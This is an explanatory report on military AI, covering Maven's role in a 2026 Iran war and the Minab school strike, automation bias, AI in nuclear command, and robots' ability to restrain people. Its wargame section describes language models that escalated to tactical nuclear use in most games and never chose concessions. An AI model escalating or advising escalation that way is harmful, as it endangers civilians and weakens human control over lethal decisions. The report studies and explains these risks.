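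Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both accounts can be true, since a person can make the final decision about every target on a list that software has compiled.

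The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, so its accuracy there is unclear. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure image recognition, not the work of a language model, and CSIS believes the system has improved dramatically since then. The share of Maven's proposals that people rejected in Iran does not seem to be public.

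### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had struck it and killed 157 people, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Amnesty International counted 156 dead and found that guided weapons had also hit 12 structures in the adjoining compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces.

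The claim that the United States was responsible is well supported, although the US government had not formally accepted responsibility by late September. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base, and officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error. Central Command declined to comment to the Post, including on the role of AI.

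Maven's part is less certain. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had taken the old military label from the records and included the site among its recommendations. They also said some staff had trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. These claims are specific, but the sources are unnamed and the Pentagon had not published its findings as of 23 October.

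Others deny that AI was to blame. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation attribute the strike to human failures in intelligence. The Los Angeles Times, as retold by The Decoder, traces the mistake to 2019, when an analyst noted that the site had changed but the note never reached the targeting database.

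These explanations are compatible. People failed to update the record, and Maven may then have added their mistake to a list of recommended targets within minutes. If the software only read the label, a more capable model given the same record would have made the same recommendation. Outdated information also caused mistaken strikes long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used maps and databases that did not show its new location.

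The more important allegation is that officials lost the chance to catch the mistake because they were in a hurry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, staff saved time both by ignoring the software's warnings and by accepting its target recommendations.

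There is no public evidence that Claude or any other language model selected the school, or that software launched the missiles without a person's approval. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

Central Command has since used more AI to prevent a repeat. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building. Officials say it still cannot correct the official databases. A person therefore has to act on each flag, and according to CNN's sources, officials ignored warnings of this kind at Minab.

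### How approval can become nominal

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress in Washington that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI also shortens the time people have to step in. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission listed five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which could have been asked how often reviewers reject a proposal.

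Psychologists were measuring automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's advice, long before language models existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that warned them of problems and some without. When the computer missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, against 97% for those without one. Students also followed the computer's wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

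Officers choosing targets may behave differently from students in a simulator, and training may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI. People with very little experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a bit more tended to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make a reviewer more likely to trust AI too much.

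Language models may strengthen the effect because they explain even their wrong answers fluently. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) also argues that developers optimise many models for user engagement, which can encourage deference. It adds that standard tests measure little of what happens when a tired officer under orders to hurry has to disagree with a model.

Arithmetic shows how much the available time matters. If ten reviewers each spend a full 24 hours checking proposed targets and divide the work equally, they have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes in total.

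| Proposed targets | Time for each, all ten on duty for 24 hours | Time for each, if every reviewer works only eight hours |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1.44 minutes (86 seconds) | 29 seconds |

A reviewer with 14 minutes can compare a recent satellite picture with an older one and ask a colleague what the building is for, but 86 seconds is only enough to read the label and confirm that it marks a building.

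To see how this might affect mistakes, suppose that 5% of the proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones when they have 14 minutes per proposal but only 30% when they have 86 seconds. These catch rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. With 1,000 proposals and 14 minutes for each, 50 are wrong and 5 get through. With 10,000 proposals and 86 seconds for each, 500 are wrong and 350 get through, which is seventy times as many mistaken approvals from ten times as many proposals.

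The Iran figures can't simply be used in this calculation, because nobody has published the number of reviewers and planners probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. Early preparation gives people more time to review targets, but the intelligence can go out of date before the strike. Staffing can also shrink. CSIS quotes an assessment of American exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the smaller team had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get less than half an hour of one person's time, even if nobody slept.

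Some reviews have reportedly been much shorter. In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. At 20 seconds per name, the ten reviewers in the example could approve 43,200 in a day.

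More time doesn't help if the reviewer has no new evidence. An officer who spent an hour comparing Maven's recommendation for Minab with the same outdated database would have found that they matched. A useful check needs separate evidence, such as a recent picture of the playground, and an officer who can delay a strike without being punished.

An army could test whether its reviewers actually check targets by adding known false ones to their list, with a block that prevents a strike on them. Airport security companies run a similar test by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. The army would also need good records. When asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. Without that information, investigators can't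 tell whether a person caught the software's mistakes or approved them.

### Should a language model fire without supervision?

The main argument against removing human approval, even if that approval is sometimes nominal, is that current models are too unreliable. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that developers train these systems instead of programming them, so nobody can reliably predict what they will do in conditions unlike their training. Engineers can write down the Phalanx's rule and work out when it will fail, but they can't do this for a model with billions of parameters.

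In war, the enemy also deliberately creates unfamiliar conditions to confuse the software. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because "they are all still camouflaged". A flaw in a model can also cause more errors than one tired gunner would, because every copy has it. A thousand drones running the same model could all misread a scene in the same way.

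People make mistakes too. In the Pentagon's figures, human analysts misidentified 16% of objects, and soldiers under fire would presumably do worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the case for autonomy is serious, because AI can process more information than any human team, and do it faster. The retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because software could compare every target on a list of 10,000 with recent pictures, which ten people could not do in a day.

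This is a good argument for letting software check targets, but a much weaker one for letting it fire without approval. A system that finds a playground in a satellite picture can warn a person without controlling the weapon. David Deptula, another retired general, similarly distinguishes in Task & Purpose between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain".

Firing without human supervision is easiest to justify when a person would be too slow, as when a missile is seconds from a ship. A large language model would also be too slow. If a model has time to reason about a target, there is usually time to ask a person, unless jamming has cut the radio link. That exception matters a great deal in Ukraine, and smaller, faster models that run on the drone would make it more tempting to rely on language models there.

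A faster system can also make more mistakes even if its error rate is lower. Suppose people working alone strike 100 targets a day and get 16% wrong, which is 16 mistakes, while a faster system strikes 1,000 a day and gets 5% wrong, which is 50. If the army was always going to strike 1,000 targets, the faster system is better, because people working alone would have made 160 mistakes over ten days. But if the army uses the extra speed to strike more targets than it otherwise would have, more people die by mistake.

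A faster campaign might still save lives by ending a war sooner. But in the Iran war, the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets by early April, and Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

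## Could AI launch a nuclear weapon?

No country has publicly given an AI system the authority to launch a nuclear weapon. In the United States, at least half a dozen people would have to act before a missile could leave its silo. But software already does some of the work before the president's decision, and AI will probably do more of it. A software error could therefore cause a nuclear war even if a person gives the order.

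### From the first warning to the launch keys

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the American launch sequence from official documents and interviews, including one with a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Suppose missiles appear to be heading for the United States.

Satellites give the first warning, using infrared sensors that detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to three command centres. Companies and the Pentagon are working on AI most openly at this step, which is already partly automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to weed out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon also plans a system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence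 data. The officers on duty still have to judge whether a signal is real.

Those officers, at Strategic Command and NORAD (the joint American and Canadian warning command), then assess how likely the attack is to be real. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the warning system compares data from two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. AI could help here too, for instance by comparing a heat signature with those of earlier launches. But the radars may need about ten minutes to detect a long-range missile, and the president may have to decide before then.

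Only the president can order a nuclear strike. Advisers may argue against it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that they must then transmit the order. A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase containing a list of prepared strike options. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose one or decide to wait. Strategic Command wants AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a person in the loop. But Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than other uses.

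To authenticate the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president but does not unlock the weapons. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. No public source describes AI being used at this step. Software that imitated the president's voice perfectly would still lack the code on the card.

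Launch crews compare the message with codes they keep in a locked safe. For land-based missiles, five two-officer crews control each group of 50, and both officers in a crew must turn their keys at the same time. Two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would fly even if the other six officers refused. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people and about 15 minutes. There is no public sign of AI here either.

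The last barrier is the lock on the weapon. The unlocking codes arrive with the order, so a crew that wanted to start a war by itself would not have them. The silos also accept commands from outside the underground control centres. If an attack knocked out those centres, people aboard a Navy aircraft, the E-6B, could launch the land-based missiles. Once a missile has left, nobody can recall or disarm it.

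An AI system trying to fire a land-based missile without the president would need either valid codes of both kinds, access to the communications network and four officers who believed the message, or a convincing imitation of the aircraft's signal. Either would be much harder than flying a drone into a truck.

Outsiders can't check all of this. The government does not publish exactly how the codes work, how confident officers must be before they wake the president, or which software prepares the briefing. Several details above, such as the length of the message, come from press accounts that no official has confirmed. Other nuclear states generally reveal even less.

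### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union came closest to leaving retaliation to a machine. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they gave an order. Engineers built Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985, to make sure that the order would still go out. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), based partly on interviews with people who worked on Soviet nuclear command, describes roughly this sequence:

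1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shocks in the ground, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers acted, special rockets flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

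None of this required AI in today's sense. Steps 2 and 3 are a few conditions, much like the rule in the Phalanx gun, and people were involved at steps 1 and 4. Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, but by Hoffman's account the leadership rejected it. Former Soviet officials have disagreed about how automatic the system could become. How Perimeter works now is secret, but the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed, and former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in a threat to the United States in 2025.

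Perimeter's purpose was sensible, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case can wait to see whether a warning is real. In that respect, a partly automatic system may have been safer than a frightened general secretary with ten minutes to decide. But the officers in the bunker could have learned little about what was happening above ground, so their approval depended heavily on the sensors.

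A government might also automate nuclear launches to frighten its enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would destroy a city. A machine that nobody can call off removes that doubt, but it also leaves nobody able to stop a mistaken launch.

### What Petrov's decision can and cannot prove

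On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not believe it. As Luisa Rodriguez tells it in a 2025 podcast interview with the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, Petrov reasoned that a real attack would empty the American silos, not begin with five missiles. By his own account, he telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false, though popular versions often say he kept it to himself. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

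The case proves that a person under great pressure can reject a machine's warning by using knowledge that the machine lacks. It doesn't show how often people would do so. Even if officers in his position rejected only half of all false alarms, this case would still have had a 50% chance of ending as it did. American officers also recognised false alarms in 1979, caused by a training tape, and in 1980, caused by a faulty chip. These cases don't show how often people would reject a false alarm either, because historians can only study the alarms that the world survived.

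It is also unclear what Petrov prevented. Rodriguez writes that a report of an attack would almost certainly have triggered retaliation. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no single officer could have started or stopped a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Russia has an interest in that account, but it is plausible because the ground radars had detected nothing.

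The case also doesn't show that software would have failed. A program with the rule "ignore any attack of fewer than 50 missiles" would have given the right answer that night, but it would also have ignored a small real attack. Scharre has a stronger objection to AI in this role. Developers have no recordings of surprise nuclear attacks to train a system on, and nobody can test it against a real one.

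### What governments have promised

The United States made its broadest promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to extend the promise to warning and advice. But a person who reads out an AI's assessment is arguably in the loop too, and a later president can replace the policy.

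Congress put a narrower statement into law in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it U.S. policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". The section does not ban any particular system or provide for penalties or inspections. It also encourages "considered use" of AI in early-warning networks.

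Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would bind the Pentagon if it became law. The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The House committee's version was less specific, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

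On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a new commitment for China. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and American officials had urged Russia and China to match it. The agreement is a political statement, not a treaty. Each government promised to leave the decision to people, but the agreement doesn't define control or limit the use of AI in warning, planning or advice. Neither side can inspect the other's systems. Verification would be difficult even between allies, because an inspector can count silos but can't see from outside what the software does, and programmers could change it the next day.

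In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to keep command systems that use AI under human control. The United States and Russia opposed it. A year later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for agreements to turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards".

### Language models in nuclear wargames

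These promises concern who decides, and several researchers have tested what language models would choose if the decision were theirs. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

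At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning a large attack on the enemy's homeland. The models differed:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
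| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that the models did not choose. Payne's program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, which it did once.

The effect of deadlines is probably more important than the ranking. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate their effects from the deadline's. Even so, testing a model with unlimited time may reveal little about how it would behave with ten minutes left. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

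Earlier studies found similar results. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

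The 95% is unreliable as a forecast for several reasons. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". The games had winners, some of the instructions described a leader as unpredictable or warned that an opportunity might not return, and no people played the same games for comparison. The study included only 21 games, and all three models have newer successors. A model may also be willing to use nuclear weapons because it is playing a game, as many people would be in a strategy game.

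Making a choice in a simulation also does not give a model access to a weapon. When Gemini chose all-out war, a program recorded the top value on its scale and updated the score. Gemini had no president's code, unlocking codes or crew with keys, and being more willing to escalate would not have given it any of these. The results might matter for real weapons because a model that leans towards escalation could give bad advice to someone who does have access.

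### False warnings, bad advice and forged messages

AI could make false warnings rarer or more common, depending on how engineers install it. Suppose that the satellites wrongly report an attack on one night in 1,000, that the radars do the same, and that their faults are unrelated. Both will be wrong on the same night once in 1,000 × 1,000 nights, or about 2,700 years. Now suppose that a single AI program interprets both sets of data, and that on one night in 10,000 it misreads them in the same way. The two sensors will then appear to confirm a false attack about once in 27 years. In this invented example, the program is ten times as reliable as either sensor, but it makes "confirmed" false attacks a hundred times as frequent. Scharre proposes checking alerts with completely independent algorithms and datasets. If AI reduced each sensor's errors separately, the system would become safer.

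Bad data can also make a warning system unreliable. In the 1980s the Soviet Union fed a computer system called VRYAN with supposed signs of American war preparations, such as stocks in blood banks. Scharre recounts that Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to send in reports, and much of the information they sent was worthless.

Bad advice gives the president a mistaken account of what an enemy is doing, rather than a false missile track to doubt. Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an American intelligence report prepared with AI wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that military aircraft were already in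 the air for a boarding operation when somebody found the mistake, and that one source believed it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources. It isn't clear what the AI contributed, and nobody has suggested that either country prepared a nuclear strike, but two nuclear powers came close to a confrontation even though people made every decision.

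An error like this could get past some of the checks in the launch sequence. If a president suddenly asked for a nuclear strike on a quiet day, senior officers would ask why, and they would have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. But false intelligence, if convincing, would seem to justify the strike. Missile crews would not catch the error either, because they can verify that an order is genuine but have almost no information about the reason for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that a human in the loop is not sufficient, since it is unclear what control means when leaders rely on AI assessments or have no time to question them. The group wants every nuclear state to carry out independent reviews of where AI enters its systems.

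Forging a launch order seems the least likely of these routes because of the codes. It may become easier as AI gets better at hacking and as the United States replaces old equipment, most of which had no internet connection, with modern networks. Scharre and Depp mention that the Pentagon is also adopting AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

Forgers could more easily deceive leaders or the public, since a fake video of an enemy president announcing an attack needs no authentication code. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii pressed the wrong button and sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. The employee's agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting it. The panic stayed local because the armed forces had detected no missile and said so. A forgery would be far more dangerous during a war, or if a sensor failed at the same moment.

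In Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, a 2024 opinion article, the AI security specialist Edouard Harris suggested that governments might give AI control of nuclear weapons if they came to believe it was better than people at spotting AI-made fakes. He thought this was less likely with nuclear weapons than with conventional ones.

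## Robots and the physical control of people

To arrest a person who fights back, a machine has to grab, restrain and move them without seriously injuring them. Robots are still bad at this, even though a missile can kill someone on another continent. But a machine can sometimes control a person without holding them, by threatening them or locking a door.

### Strength, balance, touch and energy

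Manufacturers publish figures for how much their robots can carry and how long the batteries last.

| Robot | Type | Own weight | Payload | Battery life |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid | 35 kg | About 2 kg per arm | About 2 hours |
| Apptronik Apollo, first version | Humanoid | 73 kg | 25 kg | 4 hours |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas, 2026 version | Humanoid | 90 kg | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained | 4 hours |
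| Boston Dynamics Spot | Four-legged | 33 kg | 14 kg | 90 minutes |
| Unitree B2 | Four-legged | 60 kg | 40 kg walking, 120 kg standing | 5 hours unloaded |

Many adults weigh around 80 kilograms, more than any of these humanoids can lift. The B2 could bear that weight while standing still, but it has no hands to lift a person onto its back. Moving a person is much easier if they cooperate. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a remotely piloted ground vehicle that carried a 77-year-old woman away from the front. She sat down on it as instructed by a message its operators had attached, which read "grandma, sit down".

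A robot could try to drag someone instead. If clothes and robot feet grip the floor equally well, with friction equal to half the weight pressing down, dragging a limp 80-kilogram person takes about 0.5 × 80 × 9.8 = 392 newtons. The 35-kilogram G1 could then pull with only 172 newtons before its feet slipped. Atlas could pull with 441 newtons if its arms were strong enough and it stayed upright.

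Staying upright may be harder for a robot than pulling. If a 90-kilogram humanoid stands with its toes 12 centimetres in front of its centre of mass and someone pulls it forward at a height of 1.4 metres, it starts to tip at 90 × 9.8 × 0.12 ÷ 1.4, or about 76 newtons, roughly the weight of an eight-kilogram bag. An adult can pull several times as hard. The robot can lean back or take a step, but it has to do so within a fraction of a second while keeping its grip.

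The robot also needs a sense of touch, because its own hands hide the captive's wrists from its cameras. It has to grip firmly enough to keep the wrists from slipping out without risking a broken bone. Pressure on the chest or back can stop a person from breathing, so the robot would have to tell whether the captive is struggling to escape or to breathe.

Safety limits for ordinary robots would prevent most of this. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, recommends at most 140 newtons of sustained force on the chest and 160 on the forearm or wrist. Pulling with 160 newtons on each wrist would still not move the limp person in the example. Some robots avoid contact altogether. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's software can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too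 close, so such a robot would stop just as the arrest began.

Holding someone also uses energy, since most robot motors draw current even when they push without moving. Atlas runs for four hours on a charge, so guarding a prisoner for 24 hours would take six charges. Handcuffs need no power, so a sensibly designed robot would hold the person only long enough to put them on, though fastening them on moving wrists takes precision.

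### Two success rates and a five-step arrest

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several language models control of a simulated G1 humanoid robot with three-fingered hands and a head camera (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

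Performance varied widely between tasks. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Like laundry, a person's body bends and shifts when handled, but a person is also heavier and can fight back.

Tests on real robots have given lower scores, although they are rising fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a test in which the robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot-control software,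 finds that progress was faster in the past three months than in the whole year before, but that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

A robot would have to react quickly to restrain a struggling person. Language models are slow, and Anthropic found in earlier tests that they mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. A faster controller would have to handle nearly all of the robot's movements while the captive tried to break free.

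Google DeepMind reported a much higher figure in November 2026, 96%, for picking and packing car parts. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says an Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk containers on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and boxed them in the order the line needed. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that one model tracked the workflow while another moved the hands and arms. DeepMind did not disclose how many trials the 96% is based on or how long they lasted.

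Success rates also vary with the hand and the task. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results for the previous model, from July 2026. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

Neither the 61% nor the 96% comes from a test with a resisting person. To see what such rates would mean for an arrest, suppose the robot has to reach the person, grasp an arm, bring the wrists together, fasten the handcuffs and walk the person to a van. If the five steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of completing them all is the chance of completing one raised to the fifth power.

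| Success at each step | Where the rate comes from | Chance of completing all five |
|---:|---|---:|
| 41.2% | Astra on real two-armed robots | 1% |
| 61% | Astra on a simulated humanoid | 8% |
| 80% | Invented: resistance lowers the factory rate | 33% |
| 96% | DeepMind's factory test | 82% |
| 98% | Roughly what a 90% arrest rate would require | 90% |

Both the 8% and the 82% are optimistic when a person resists. A metal bracket stays still and weighs the same on every attempt, while a person can pull away, grab a tool, call friends, lie on their hands or learn from the robot's mistakes. A robot that drops a bracket can usually pick it up again. One retry at every step would raise the 61% robot's chance of finishing from 8% to about 44%, but a person who breaks free may be gone before the second attempt. Some failures are also much worse than dropping a part, such as breaking a person's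 arm while completing an arrest.

Assuming that the steps are independent can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose that 61% of people cooperate completely and 39% resist so well that every step fails. Each step then succeeds 61% of the time, and so does the whole arrest, because the same people cooperate throughout. The statistics would make the robot look competent even though it had never arrested anyone who resisted.

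### When soldiers surrender to machines

People who expect a machine to shoot them may raise their hands and walk to the place of captivity themselves, so the machine doesn't have to grip them or keep them upright. It needs only a weapon or explosive that they believe it will use and a way to tell them what to do.

In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The Wall Street Journal, which interviewed him and the drone's operators, reported that the operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region without using infantry in the assault. By its account, one explosive ground robot blew up at the soldiers' dugout, and they held up a sign offering to surrender as another approached.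 Soldiers operated the machines remotely in both cases.

The largest reported case is less clear. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces dropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines during an offensive called Vivaldi. People in distant command centres controlled them. CNN could not verify the claims about the surrender, and the robots may not have been the main cause. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, the chief of staff of the Ukrainian corps involved stresses that the Russians were completely surrounded and had run out of supplies. Troops in that position might well have surrendered to ordinary infantry.

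An armed robot can also keep people out of a place without capturing anyone. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes a Droid TW 12.7, a remotely operated ground robot with a machine gun, that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days, apparently in two-day stints. But enemies can attack such robots. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that the robots lost to Russian drones.

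None of these cases shows software deciding to take a prisoner. To do that safely, a machine would have to recognise a surrender, stop its attack and notice if the person later picked up a rifle. A detector trained only to find soldiers would give the same label to a soldier who is aiming and one whose hands are up. The Ukrainian operators could understand a gesture or a handwritten sign, and soldiers still had to search and guard the prisoners.

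### Police robots and drones

American police have already used a robot to kill someone. On 7 July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot and killed five officers, then held out for hours inside a college building. Police put about half a kilogram of explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it by remote control to a wall near him, and detonated the explosive, killing him. Officers chose the target, the route and when to detonate. A grand jury declined to charge them.

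A case in Lubbock, Texas, came closer to an arrest. In November 2024, a remotely controlled police robot fired tear gas into the motel room of an armed man, who shot at it and threw a sheet over it. When he came out, the robot drove onto him and pinned him until officers took over. Using a robot's weight instead of hands avoids most of the problems with grip but could easily crush someone.

Patrol robots could also use nets to avoid wrestling people. The Chinese company Logon Technology makes the RT-G, a ball-shaped robot weighing about 125 kilograms that police in Wenzhou tried out in 2024. The company says the robot can carry a net launcher and tear gas, but that does not establish that software decides when to fire.

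San Francisco tried to write rules before a case arose. A 2021 California law requires local politicians to approve police policies on military equipment, including robots. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was adequate. The police department said it had no plans to arm robots with guns but might equip them with explosives, as Dallas police had. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later and banned lethal force by robot for the time being.

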